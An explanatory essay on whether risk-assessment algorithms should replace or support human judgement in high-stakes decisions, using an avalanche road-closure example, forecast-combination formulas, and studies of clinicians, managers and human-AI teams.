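# Algorithms as support for or substitute for human judgement in high-stakes risk assessment

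## What is the difference between replacing a judgement and supporting it?

A risk-assessment algorithm is a formula or computer program that uses recorded facts to estimate how likely some harm is. Judges receive such estimates about defendants awaiting trial, child-protection workers about reported families, doctors about patients, and avalanche forecasters about snow-covered slopes. In all these fields, people disagree about whether the estimate should replace a trained person's judgement or inform it.

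Suppose an official must decide before the morning traffic whether to close a road below a steep slope in a mountain valley. Forty centimetres of snow have fallen overnight, and the wind has moved much of it around. An avalanche may hit a bus if she leaves the road open, but closing it would cut a village off from its school and hospital, and may well be unnecessary.

Deciding whether to close a road because of avalanche danger involves several steps. Someone has to gather information, such as snow depths from automatic stations, the wind record, and a call from a plough driver who saw a small slide at five o'clock. The forecaster uses this information to estimate the probability that an avalanche will reach the road in the next few hours. She then has to weigh the consequences of being wrong in either direction and choose whether to close the road, leave it open, or close it for two hours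 while a team brings the snow down with explosives. Finally, she has to carry out the decision and explain it to the people waiting at the barrier. Only the estimate is a prediction. With a long enough record of avalanches, we can check whether her estimates were any good, but not whether a given reduction in danger justified delaying four hundred commuters for an hour.

Some of her information comes ready-made in the public avalanche forecast, which a national or regional warning service publishes, usually daily, through the winter. In Switzerland, this is the WSL Institute for Snow and Avalanche Research SLF in Davos. European services rate the danger on a five-level scale: 1 (low), 2 (moderate), 3 (considerable), 4 (high) and 5 (very high). The level depends on how easily avalanches release, in how many places, and how large they may become. For dry-snow avalanches, the Swiss service also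 divides levels from 2 upwards into minus, equal and plus, so 3+ is near the top of "considerable" and 3− near the bottom. A danger level describes a whole region, so the official still has to work out what 3+ means for a particular gully above a road.

### Who takes which step

Suppose the road service acquires a program that computes, every morning, the probability that an avalanche will reach the road. The effect depends more on which steps the program performs, and whether the official still performs them too, than on the program itself.

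The program's use is *competitive* if it does the same task as the person and the more accurate of the two is supposed to take over. The service would let both make estimates for some winters, compare their errors, and then rely on whichever had been more accurate. The program's use is *complementary* if either supplies something the other lacks and the decision draws on both. The program might simulate the layers of the snowpack on slopes where nobody has dug a pit. Or the program and the official might each make an estimate, and the service might combine the two. Both then do the same step, as in competitive use, but the service continues to use both estimates.

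Competitive use can also replace human judgement at only one step. A program that makes the estimate but leaves the weighing and choosing to the official replaces much less judgement than a barrier that drops automatically when a reading exceeds a set limit. People who argue about "replacing human judgement" often have different steps in mind, and some of their disagreement disappears once they say which steps they mean.

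Irving Statler sorted automated systems in a similar way in *A Voyage to Mars*, a lecture from the early 1990s. He managed NASA's project on human factors in space exploration and worried about how crews and machines would share work far from help. He proposed that a machine should do a job alone when it can sense, process and control everything the job requires accurately enough, and when it works reliably even in unpredictable situations. His example was an aircraft's automatic yaw damper. People need no computer's help to make a decision when their own senses suffice and they have time to act. In the cases between these, the person and the machine can each sense features of the situation that the other cannot, so neither can establish the true state of things alone.

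The road case falls in between, at least for now. The stations take measurements all night in places where nobody could stand, but only the official gets the plough driver's call. What she learns from it is *private information*, meaning facts that the person has and the algorithm does not. Statler's scheme also allows for replacement. If the service could feed every relevant fact into the program, and the program proved reliable in unusual as well as ordinary weather, then by his criterion the program should take over the estimate.

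The steps are less separable than they look in a list. Statler describes a China Airlines 747 that gradually lost power in an outer engine in 1985. The autopilot compensated for the growing pull to one side until it reached its limit, and by then the crew had too little time to find the cause. The decision was still the pilots' to make, but they lacked the information they would have had from flying the aircraft by hand. This is one accident in one industry, but the mechanism seems fairly general. Someone who no longer performs one step may be worse placed to perform the next.

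### Measuring a better estimate

Comparing an algorithm's forecasts with a person's, or testing whether combining them helps, requires a measure of error. For probabilities, error has at least two aspects. *Discrimination* is how well a forecast separates the mornings when an avalanche reaches the road from the mornings when none does. *Calibration* is whether events given a probability of, say, 10% happen about 10% of the time.

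A forecast can be well calibrated without discriminating, or discriminate without being well calibrated. Imagine 100 mornings, with an avalanche on the road on five of them. One forecaster says 5% every morning. Her calibration is perfect, but her forecasts don't help the road service choose which mornings to close the road. Another says 60% on the five avalanche mornings and 40% on the other 95. His discrimination is perfect, but his calibration is poor, because an avalanche occurred every time he said 60% and never when he said 40%. Suppose the service closes the road whenever the probability is above 10%. This cut-off is a *decision threshold*, and where it should lie depends on the consequences of acting and of failing to act. The service would never close the road if it used her forecasts and would close it every morning if it used his.

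Suppose two forecasters estimate the chance of an avalanche each morning. The first says 5% every day, and avalanches happen on 5% of days. The second says 60% on every day that has an avalanche and 40% on every other day. A common measure of accuracy averages the squared gap between the forecast and what happened, counting an avalanche as 1 and no avalanche as 0. The first forecaster is more accurate on this measure, with an error of 0.0475 against 0.16. But anyone with the record of past mornings could read the second forecaster's 60% as "yes" and 40% as "no" and have a perfect forecast, whereas nothing in the record would improve the first forecaster's estimates. Choosing the forecaster with the smaller average error can therefore mean choosing the wrong one, whether the forecasters are people or programs.

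### Three claims that people run together

Write L for the average error, or loss, over the same set of cases: L(person) for the person alone, L(algorithm) for the algorithm alone, and L(team) for the estimate that the person arrives at with the algorithm's help. People who say that algorithms should support human judgement may mean any of the following:

- The person does better with the algorithm than without it: L(team) < L(person).
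- The two together do better than the better of them alone: L(team) < min{L(person), L(algorithm)}. This is *complementarity*.
- The person should keep the decision whatever the accuracy. No inequality expresses this.

The inequality for complementarity is standard in research on human-AI interaction, and *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) states it in this form. It is stricter than the claim above it whenever the algorithm performs better than the person. For example, a weak forecaster who copies a good program's output every morning does much better than before, but no better than the program alone.

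*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) compares an AI agent that supports human players with the same agent playing alone. In the experiment, 1,600 people played 16,000 rounds of a game in which they fight a spreading wildfire, tile by tile. The agent scored the possible moves, and the system let the player choose only among those that scored within a set margin of the best. By widening or narrowing this margin, the researchers could give players anything from complete freedom to no choice at all. Players with this support did about 30% better than players without it and a little over 2% better than the agent alone.

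The experiment found complementarity, but in a game whose players had to choose from the set of options they were offered. The agent alone already did far better than unaided people, so letting it play by itself would have achieved most of the improvement. Reported without this context, the 30% gain over unaided people would look like strong evidence for support, but it is nearly as good evidence for replacement. Whether the further 2% gain over the agent alone is worth a person's time depends on what is at stake.

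A stricter standard for complementarity is easy to mistake for the usual one, which requires the combined estimate to have a lower average error than either the official or the program alone. Suppose that on two mornings the official's errors are 0.1 and 0.5, the program's are 0.4 and 0.1, and the combined estimate's error is 0.2 both times. The averages are 0.30, 0.25 and 0.20, so the combination meets the usual standard. Ferrario (2026), in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, considers a benchmark that takes the smaller of the official's and the program's errors each morning, then averages them. That average is 0.10, so the combination fails the stricter standard.

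Ferrario proves that for yes-or-no events, no combined probability between the two original ones can beat this benchmark. This holds for any error measure that never penalises putting more probability on what actually happened. The avalanche either comes or it does not, so whichever of the two original probabilities is closer to the outcome is at least as good as anything in between. To do better, the team must go outside that range. For example, two people who have independent grounds for 70% may together conclude that the probability is higher.

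Ferrario suggests that researchers may have to revise how they study complementarity if the strict benchmark is the right one for high-stakes decisions. That benchmark seems too strict for the road, because at six in the morning nobody knows whether the official's estimate or the program's will be closer. The available alternatives to the team are to leave the estimate to the official all winter or to the program all winter, and the ordinary inequality compares the team with these.

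Even so, the ordinary test has limits. Ferrario and colleagues point out that it is relative, so a poor forecaster and a poor program can pass it by being less bad together. It also uses an average, so a gain over the whole set of cases can hide losses in some group of them. For avalanches, the group to worry about would be the few days of extreme snowfall, which hardly affect a winter's average but on which most of the harm may happen. The test doesn't measure the size of the gain or the time, training and attention needed to achieve it. One can also apply it only after the outcomes are known. A good record from past winters gives the official some reason to trust the procedure, but it doesn't show whether she should trust the program or her own judgement on a particular day.

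Some people argue that a person should keep the final decision no matter how accurate the program is. They think that those who bear a risk are owed an answer from somebody who can be held responsible, or that a machine should not weigh a village's interests against a bus driver's. These may be good reasons, but experiments on accuracy cannot confirm or refute them. If the program is better and the official's changes make its estimates worse, giving her the final word means accepting some extra avalanches on open roads or some extra days of unnecessary closure, and anyone who argues for it should be willing to say how many.

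### From Meehl's contest to Jordan's objection

The question of whether experts or formulas predict better is older than modern computing. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared two ways of forecasting outcomes such as how a patient would fare. In the clinical method an expert combines the facts mentally, and in the statistical method a formula combines them. A later review of his work, *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), describes the issue as whether clinical or statistical *combinations* of data predict better. Meehl's comparison was therefore about how to turn information into an estimate. It left open who should gather the information, and a formula could still use an interviewer's impressions as input.

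By 1954 there were about twenty studies comparing clinicians with formulas, depending on how borderline cases are counted. Meehl scored one for the clinicians, but its statistics turned out to be inflated and it should have counted as a draw. In all the others the formula did at least as well as the clinician, although many of the formulas were far from the best possible. The clinicians always had the facts that went into the formula, and in several studies they had additional information. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reproduces a 1996 preface in which Meehl cites 136 studies from many fields, of which no more than 5 percent favoured the clinician. The rest include draws, so the formula did not win all of them, but these results make it hard to maintain that clinicians usually do better.

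A 1951 report on air traffic control, edited by the psychologist Paul Fitts, contained eleven statements about what people do better than machines and vice versa. Designers used them to divide up work, assigning each function to whichever did it better. J. C. R. Licklider's *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) instead proposed dividing work by type, with people setting the goals, determining the criteria and evaluating the results, and computers doing the routine work that prepares the way for a decision.

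In 1963 Nehemiah Jordan objected to comparing people with machines at all, though he did not dispute the facts on the list. He argued that the comparison requires describing the person in a machine's terms, and that an engineer with such a description can generally build something that performs better. The comparison therefore leads to designing the person out of the system. Statler summarises this as "men and machines are not comparable, they are complementary", citing Jordan but not marking the words as a quotation. Statler also contrasts a "competition for assignment of duties" with designs in which people and machines complement each other.

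Straitouri and colleagues also cite Jordan, for the idea that people and machines can achieve more together than separately. This is rather different from Jordan's own view, because the modern inequality puts person and algorithm on one scale and subtracts, and he objected to that comparison. The inequality also leaves out contributions such as a plough driver's phone call, which has no average error to enter into the formula. Critics of Jordan's followers, however, complained that "complementary" gave an engineer no guidance on what to automate and that no result could count against it. The inequality is worth testing because a result can count against it.

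### The case for support and the case for replacement

The argument that an algorithm adds most as support for a person can be put as follows:

Premise 1: Person and algorithm have different information, or their errors fall on different cases.

Premise 2: People can use the algorithm's output well, following it when it is the better guide and departing from it when they have good reason to.

Premise 3: Some parts of the decision are not predictions.

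Conclusion: The algorithm does more good in support of the person than in the person's place.

The first two premises depend on each other. The plough driver's call is useful only if the official adjusts her estimate by roughly the right amount when she hears it; if she overreacts, the program would have done better without her. Exactly when the official and the program together do better than the program alone is a mathematical question as well as a psychological one. Premise 3 does not depend on the other two, and would hold even if people made every estimate they adjusted worse. But people tend to infer too much from it. Someone has to decide how much danger justifies closing a road, but it does not follow that the same person should adjust the probability each morning.

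The case for replacement begins with consistency. An ordinary forecasting formula returns the same estimate whenever it is given the same measurements, and people do not reliably do so. An *override*, a human decision that departs from the algorithm's recommendation, helps only if the person can tell when the algorithm is wrong and when it merely looks wrong. If she can't, she replaces a smaller error with a larger one, and if this happens often, her right to intervene makes the road more dangerous or closes it needlessly. Defenders of replacement can also accept Premise 3 in full. The community can debate once, in summer and with the consequences laid out, how high the probability must be for the road to close. The program can then apply that threshold through the winter, so that people settle the questions of value without changing any of its estimates.

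Meehl's record supports this side, and it counts most heavily against a careless version of Premise 1, which assumes that extra information is enough to make the expert more accurate. Clinicians had extra information and still did not outperform the formula. But Meehl compared the expert alone with the formula alone, and the expert may have known a fact that would have improved the formula's estimate. An official who is less accurate than the program on average may be the only one who knows about the slide at five o'clock. Defenders of support can raise this possibility, but to show that it happens they need to measure the error of the official and the program together, which Meehl's comparison did not do.

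## When are a person and an algorithm together more accurate than either alone?

An official who makes larger errors than the program may still be able to improve its estimates. The simplest way is for the road service to average the official's estimate with the program's, so nobody has to judge which estimate to trust. Whether averaging helps depends on the size of the errors in each and on how often both are wrong in the same direction.

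### Averaging two estimates

Suppose the official and the program each estimate, in decimetres, how deep the snow lies at the top of the gully. Both are unbiased, so their errors average zero over a long winter. The standard deviation, which is roughly the typical size of an error, is s1 for the official and s2 for the program. The correlation r between their errors is 1 if the official's error is always the same positive multiple of the program's, 0 if the errors have no linear relationship, and negative if one tends to overestimate when the other underestimates.

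If the errors on one morning are e1 and e2, the error of the average is (e1 + e2)/2, and its square is (e1² + e2² + 2·e1·e2)/4. Over many mornings e1² averages s1², e2² averages s2², and the product e1·e2 averages r·s1·s2. So:

variance of the average's error = (s1² + s2² + 2·r·s1·s2)/4

Suppose the official's forecast errors have a standard deviation of 1.0 and the program's have a standard deviation of 0.8. If the correlation between their errors, r, is 0.3, the average of the two forecasts has an error variance of (1 + 0.64 + 0.48)/4 = 0.53, or a standard deviation of about 0.73, so it is more accurate than the program alone. If r is 0.9, the standard deviation is about 0.88, and the service would do better to use the program alone. The average and the program are equally accurate at r = 0.575. If the official's standard deviation were above about 1.4, the plain average would be less accurate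 than the program even if the official's and the program's errors were uncorrelated.

The service doesn't have to weight the estimates equally. If the official's estimate gets weight w and the program's gets 1 − w, the error variance is smallest when

w = (s2² − r·s1·s2) / (s1² + s2² − 2·r·s1·s2)

This is positive only if r is below s2/s1, here 0.8. On mornings when the program is one decimetre too high, the official is on average r·s1/s2 decimetres too high. If that is less than one, moving from the program's estimate towards hers brings the service closer to the truth. If it is more than one, she tends to make a larger error in the same direction as the program, and the service should move away from her estimate. Ferrario similarly interprets the best weight as depending on whether the disagreement between person and algorithm corrects the algorithm's error.

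At r = 0.3, the best weighting gives the official's estimate about a third of the weight and lowers the standard deviation to 0.71, hardly better than plain averaging. At r = 0.7, plain averaging is less accurate than the program alone. The best weighting is still more accurate, but its standard deviation is 0.79, compared with 0.80 for the program, a gain that would hardly justify consulting the official.

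Bates and Granger published this way of weighting pairs of forecasts in 1969. As the review *Forecast combinations* (2022) explains, the best-weighted combination never has a larger error variance than the better of the two forecasts. This guarantee requires the true values of s1, s2 and r, but a service has to estimate them from past winters. Estimates of the correlation are often so poor that Bates and Granger suggested ignoring it and weighting each forecast by the inverse of its past squared error. Later tests on many more series supported this suggestion. In the example, this rule gives the official's forecast 39% of the weight whatever r is. At r = 0.9 the combination then has a standard deviation of 0.86, so the rule includes her forecast even when leaving it out would be more accurate. Any service that combines forecasters' drafts with a model's output, as the Swiss avalanche service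 does, has to choose a rule for weighting them.

In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) had people and neural networks classify 4,800 images with varying amounts of visual noise. They estimated that the underlying confidence scores of a person and a network had a correlation of about 0.4, compared with about 0.7 for two people and 0.65 to 0.75 for two networks. Correlations between confidence scores can't be put directly into the formula above, but these suggest that a person can add something to a network that another network would not. When the network was weak enough, pairing it with a person did not always beat pairing two people.

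A correlation of 0.4 may not carry over to avalanches, because the official and the program use data from many of the same weather stations. When a wind sensor ices up, both may be wrong. If she looks at the program's estimate before forming her own, their errors will probably become even more alike.

### Knowing something the program does not

Averaging treats the official's estimate as a second opinion on the same question. Her private information can be more useful than that.

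Suppose the snow depth at the top of the gully is the snowfall plus the snow added by wind. The program measures the snowfall exactly but assumes an average amount of wind-blown snow, so its errors have a standard deviation of 0.8. The official has learned from a plough driver exactly how much snow the wind added, but she guesses the snowfall, so her errors are larger, with a standard deviation of 1.0. If their errors are uncorrelated, averaging the two estimates reduces the standard deviation to 0.64. Putting her wind figure into the program's calculation instead eliminates the error.

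Real cases are never this simple, but the example shows why a person's average accuracy is a poor guide to what she can contribute. It also shows that, besides the fact itself, the official needs some idea of what the program has already counted. If the program has a sensor on the ridge and she adds the driver's figure to its estimate, she counts the same snow twice.

Usually the person using an algorithm can't change its calculation. She sees a finished estimate and must decide how far to move from it, and she should move further in some cases than in others. Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022) model this situation in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*. They sort cases into kinds, and the person and the algorithm each have an average loss on each kind. They assume that the team's loss on a kind of case depends only on those two losses and always lies between them.

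In their example, doctors grade a disease from 0 to 5. The doctors are off by 0.75 grades on average and the algorithm by 0.5. Patient records come in two equally common kinds, here called A and B:

| Case | Doctors' loss on A / B | Algorithm's loss on A / B | Weight on doctors, A / B | Team's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large differences, sensible weights | 1.15 / 0.35 | 0.2 / 0.8 | 0.25 / 0.75 | 0.45 |
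| Smaller differences, same weights | 1.0 / 0.5 | 0.35 / 0.65 | 0.25 / 0.75 | 0.53 |
| Smaller differences, wrong way round | 1.0 / 0.5 | 0.35 / 0.65 | 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.79 |

The doctors and the algorithm have the same average losses in every row. The team beats both only in the top row, where their strengths differ a lot and the doctors rely on themselves mainly where they are better. When the two differ less, the team does worse than the algorithm even if the doctors rely on themselves in the same way, and it does worse than either when the doctors trust themselves on the wrong records.

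Donahue and colleagues turn this into a general condition for cases where the algorithm is better on average. Let H and A be the average losses of the person and the algorithm. The team beats both if and only if

(H − A) × (average weight on the person) < Cov(weight on the person, D)

D is how far the algorithm's loss on a kind of case exceeds its average loss, minus the same figure for the person. The covariance, Cov, is large when the person gets more weight on the kinds of case where D is high. In the top row, the left side is 0.125 and the right side is 0.175, and the difference of 0.05 equals the team's gain over the algorithm. The condition can hold even when the person and the algorithm both do worse on the same records, as long as one of them does much worse.

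Under the same assumptions, complementarity is impossible if one party is at least as good as the other on every kind of case, or if the weight on the person never changes. The last result differs from that of the averaging formula, where a fixed weight of one half was enough to beat the program, because Donahue and colleagues average losses and the formula averages estimates. If the official is one decimetre too high and the program one too low, the average of their estimates is exactly right, but the average of their losses is still one decimetre. The assumption that the team's loss lies between the two individual losses seems too restrictive for numerical estimates, because it rules out such cancellation.

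If the team achieves complementarity in this model, at least one kind of case gains nothing compared with the person working alone. In the top row, the loss on B rises from 0.35 for the doctors alone to 0.46 for the team. If B were the records of one ethnic group, the team would do better on average but worse for that group. However, every group may gain where errors can cancel.

### Telling who is right

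All this assumes that the weights reflect the relative accuracy of the person and the algorithm. Confidence can be a misleading guide to that accuracy even when both forecasters are perfectly calibrated, although a forecaster who gives 90% seems to know more than one who gives 55%.

Suppose avalanches occur on half of all storm mornings, and today an official and a program each put the chance of one at 70%. If their evidence is independent given whether an avalanche occurs, the combined probability is about 84%. If both rely on the same reading from the same sensor, it is still 70%. A formula that uses only the two forecasts gives the same answer in both cases, so it must be wrong in at least one.

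Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, study fixed rules that turn the probabilities given by calibrated forecasters into a yes or a no. They prove that unless such a rule essentially always follows the same forecaster, there is some situation in which it is correct less often than the least accurate forecaster. The result applies to averaging, majority votes and following whoever is more confident.

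In an invented example, the official and the program both forecast avalanches in two gullies, on 150 mornings in each, and every forecast is a probability of either 10% or 60%.

| Official / program | Mornings in each gully | Avalanches, west gully | Avalanches, east gully |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% / 10% | 90 | 0 | 10 |
| 10% / 60% | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 60% / 10% | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 60% / 60% | 40 | 20 | 30 |

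Each forecaster is perfectly calibrated in both gullies, with avalanches on 10 of the 100 mornings given a 10% chance and on 30 of the 50 given 60%. If a forecast above 50% counts as predicting an avalanche, each forecaster is right on 120 of the 150 mornings. If the service follows whoever is further from 50%, it expects no avalanche on the 20 mornings when the forecasters disagree. This is right every time in the east gully, which raises the service's total to 130, but wrong every time in the west gully, where the total falls to 110, worse than either forecaster alone. If the service instead expects an avalanche whenever either forecaster gives 60%, the results swap, and the service can't tell from the forecasts alone which gully is which.

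The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that teams usually fail. It also treats a missed avalanche and an unnecessary closure as equally bad, though a road service wouldn't. There is an exception for a forecaster who is certain. If the official has seen the snow lying on the road, the service should follow her whatever the program's estimate. The exception requires that she is never wrong when she gives a probability of 100%, so feeling certain or giving 95% isn't enough. Peng and colleagues use this exception to suggest a division of labour in which one party normally decides and the other only corrects obvious errors.

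There are two other ways to handle conflicting forecasts. Majority votes and similar rules work if the forecasters' errors are independent, but nobody can guarantee that for an official and a program that read the same stations. The service can also keep a record of both forecasts and the outcomes, and learn from it which forecast to follow in which cases. In the gullies example, the 20 disagreements would be enough to learn this, but a real service may have to wait many winters for 20 informative disagreements about a large avalanche.

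Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, analyse the cases where the person and the algorithm disagree. When two yes-or-no judgements differ, exactly one of them is right. If the team always accepts a judgement on which both agree, it can differ from the algorithm only by siding with the person. It is therefore more accurate than the algorithm if and only if siding with the person corrects more errors than it introduces, a condition Campagner and colleagues call Human Correction. Similarly, the team is more accurate than the person if and only if siding with the algorithm corrects more errors than it introduces, which they call Algorithmic Correction. For a team that always accepts shared judgements, the two conditions together are necessary and sufficient for complementarity, meaning that the team is more accurate than either alone.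 If the algorithm is more accurate than the person, checking Human Correction is enough.

This is close to bookkeeping, but it is useful because it doesn't assume calibration or any particular way of combining judgements. It is also compatible with the no-free-lunch theorem, because the rules in the theorem use only the two probabilities, whereas the official may use anything about the situation, including what they learn from a phone call.

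The paper applies these conditions to seven sets of clinical data. In each, clinicians made a diagnosis, saw the output of a real or simulated AI system, and then made a final decision. In three of the seven, clinicians and AI together were more accurate than either alone. Compared with clinicians alone, accuracy rose by about nine percentage points in a study of spinal X-rays and by about 1.5 and 3 points in two endoscopy studies. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, and Human Correction failed.

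Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong AI makes people less willing to correct it, but from their own counts, clinicians seem to have corrected the AI too freely. In the study of knee scans, clinicians and AI disagreed 507 times. The clinicians kept their original diagnosis in 440 of these cases and ended up right in 248 of the 507, whereas they would have been right in 284 if they had followed the AI every time. In all four unsuccessful studies, clinicians rejected correct advice far more often than they gave up a correct diagnosis for wrong advice.

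The three successes also fit this reading. In each, the clinicians were at least slightly more accurate than the AI to begin with, so they only had to improve on their own accuracy, and accepting some good advice was enough. These were not controlled comparisons of strong and weak AI systems, so the pattern may have other causes, but it suggests that the clinicians had no good way to tell whether they or the AI was right. Campagner and colleagues connect this with metacognitive sensitivity, the ability to be more confident when one is right than when one is wrong. The clinicians needed that and also some idea of when the AI fails. If an algorithm is right in 56% of disagreements, as in the knee study, a person choosing between the two judgements must pick correctly more than 56% of the time to be more accurate than the algorithm alone.

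### Gains for the average team and for each person

Suppose a road service has two officials, who score 60 and 80 out of 100 working alone, and a program that scores 70. Given the program, the weaker official copies it and scores 70, while the stronger one ignores it and still scores 80. Their average is now 75, which is higher than the 70 that the officials average alone and that the program scores alone. But neither official working with the program scores higher than the better of the two would alone. The service could get the same average by replacing the weaker official with the program and letting the stronger one work without it.

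*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether people and a language model manage inventory better together than either does alone. In a classroom experiment, 69 participants managed the stock of three products, with a different form of assistance for each. On a normalised measure of profit, people who had only a standard inventory formula's recommendation scored 0.466, a language model that used the formula and decided alone scored 0.482, and people who saw the language model's recommendation and reasoning before deciding scored 0.534. Averaged over the products, the combination's gain over the better alternative was about 10%.

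Nobody managed the same product both with and without the language model, so Baek and colleagues couldn't observe any individual's gain, but they could estimate the minimum share of people who gained. Suppose 80% of people would score 50 or less by taking the better of their own result and the model's, but only 30% score 50 or less with the model's help. Then the help must have raised at least half of all people above 50. Using this method, they estimated that at least 60%, 30% and 36% of people gained on the three products, though with wide margins of error.

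This is evidence against a pure sorting effect, but it is weaker than it looks. The average individual gain was clearly positive for only one product. For another, the estimate was slightly negative, which suggests that some participants did worse than they or the model would have done alone. Luck may also inflate the shares, because the language model's performance varies from run to run and the researchers compared people with its average. Somebody who copied a lucky run would therefore count as having gained.

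The participants' behaviour is more convincing evidence. In one game some orders never arrived, but the formula kept counting them as on their way, and the language model did not always detect this. People ordered more to make up for the missing orders. Baek and colleagues think that people and the language model used the same sort of contextual reasoning, but that their errors were different enough (r in the averaging formula was low enough) for each to correct some of the other's.

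### Is complementarity the right standard?

When the algorithm is more accurate than a person, the person can improve just by copying it. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that it is then unclear why the person should take part at all, unless law or ethics requires it. Complementarity is an attractive standard mainly because a team that meets it benefits from both the person and the algorithm. Pooled experiments suggest that few teams meet that standard.

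The standard also has critics. Suppose five winters of records show that the official and the program together made smaller errors than either alone. The result might be due to cancelling errors, the plough driver's calls, one gifted official, or chance. What we should expect when the official retires or the program is updated depends on which explanation is right, and the score doesn't show which is right. Ferrario and colleagues make this criticism of the research in general. Existing accounts mention differences in information and ability but don't explain how a person and an algorithm reconcile their judgements.

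They reply by keeping complementarity but giving it a smaller role. They start from reliabilism, the view in epistemology that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. For a villager deciding whether to accept the road service's estimate, the question is then whether the official and the program, working together as they usually do, form a reliable process. A record of complementarity is some evidence that they do, as are tests in unusual conditions, sound measurements, training, and having someone whose job is to notice when performance declines.

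On this view, complementarity is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliability. An official who always defers to a perfect program is part of a very reliable process, even though no team can beat that program. A poor official and a poor program may be more accurate together than either is alone and still be unreliable. Ferrario and colleagues also want researchers to weigh the gain from cooperation against its cost. They call complementarity efficient if the reduction in loss per unit of cost exceeds a minimum that the institution sets in advance. In their example, a forensic examiner compares voices with the help of software. Working together improves the results slightly, but each extra check takes scarce time and delays court cases, so the laboratory is right not to pursue every possible gain.

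This seems a good account of what a successful record is worth, but it doesn't explain why a team succeeds. To learn why, a service would have to measure how correlated the official's and the program's errors are, check which of them was right when they disagreed, and find out what the official knew that the program did not.

Ferrario and colleagues advise regulators not to make complementarity a legal requirement, and the averaging formula gives another reason not to. With r = 0.3 and equal weights, the official and the program with a standard deviation of 0.8 are complementary, because the errors of their average have a standard deviation of 0.73. If a better program with a standard deviation of 0.5 replaces the first, the average improves to 0.62, but the pair is no longer complementary, because the new program is more accurate alone. A regulator who required complementarity would therefore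 approve the worse program and reject the better one.

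## What happened when people and algorithms were combined in experiments, courts and hospitals?

To test for complementarity, a study has to measure the average error of the person alone, the algorithm alone, and the two together on comparable cases. Many studies measure only two of these. Comparing people who have an algorithm with people who don't can show that the algorithm helps them, but not whether it would do better alone. Studies that compare experts with a formula, as Meehl did, don't measure how well the two perform together.

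### Experts with the right to overrule

Much of the evidence for replacement comes from comparisons like Meehl's. *Clinical versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 of them, all about human health and behaviour. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, the formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies and the experts in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate, which still favours the formulas because they cost much less than an expert's time. The experts did relatively worse when the data included an interview, which counts against the view that meeting the patient gives them an advantage.

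Experts who are given a formula and left free to overrule it make too many exceptions. Meehl had supplied the standard example of a justified exception: a formula predicts that a man will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight, but we know that he has just broken his leg, so we ignore the formula. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1989), in *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment*, accepted the example but thought it a poor guide to practice. A broken leg is easy to recognise, and there is little doubt that it will keep him at home, whereas experts usually overrule formulas for weaker reasons.

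Suppose a formula gives the right yes-or-no answer in 80% of cases. An expert who overrules it in 100 cases chosen at random corrects about 20 errors and introduces about 80. She meets the condition that Campagner and colleagues call Human Correction only if the formula is wrong in more than half of the cases she overrules.

Dawes and colleagues described a study that compared a statistical rule alone, clinicians alone, and clinicians who had seen the rule's answer. The task was to diagnose progressive brain dysfunction from intelligence-test results. The rule was right in 83% of new cases, inexperienced clinicians in 63% and experienced ones in 58%. Seeing the rule's answer raised inexperienced clinicians to 68% and experienced ones to 75%, but both groups would have been right more often if they had always followed the rule.

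In *Database Models and Managerial Intuition*, Blattberg and Hoch (1990) combined a statistical model's forecasts with a manager's on five business forecasting problems. The combination beat both the model and the manager on all five. On average, it raised R², the share of the variation in outcomes that a forecast accounts for, by 0.09 over the better single forecast. That is a 16% increase, which implies a rise from about 0.56 to about 0.65. Blattberg and Hoch also examined the simplest rule for combining the forecasts, which gives the manager and the model equal weight.

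A fixed rule gave these managers' judgement some weight in every forecast, so they didn't have to decide when the model was wrong. In Meehl's terms this is still a statistical combination of data, with human judgement as one of the inputs. Blattberg and Hoch therefore provide evidence for including managers' judgement in the forecast, but not for letting managers make the final decision. Their five business problems are also a small sample compared with 136 studies, although those studies never tested a combination of human judgement and a model.

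### Pooled results from hundreds of experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, collected 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that reported results for people alone, AI alone and people with AI. These gave 370 comparisons. The researchers put the different kinds of score on one scale using Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores, with a correction for small samples. On average, people with AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever of people or AI did better alone.

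The result depended on the type of task. Risk assessment is a decision task, in which people choose from a fixed set of options. In tasks of this kind, which supplied about 85% of the comparisons, the combination scored 0.27 lower than the better party alone. In creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, it scored 0.19 higher. With only 34 comparisons, this gain could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

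It depended even more on who was stronger alone. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. One research team had used the same procedure, and an AI with the same accuracy, for several tasks, and Vaccaro and colleagues use two of these as an illustration:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
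|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

They suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. That may be right, but in more than 95% of the systems the person made the final decision, which could produce the same pattern without any such skill. People who were already better than the AI, like the clinicians in the data that Campagner and colleagues analysed, only had to accept some good advice to improve.

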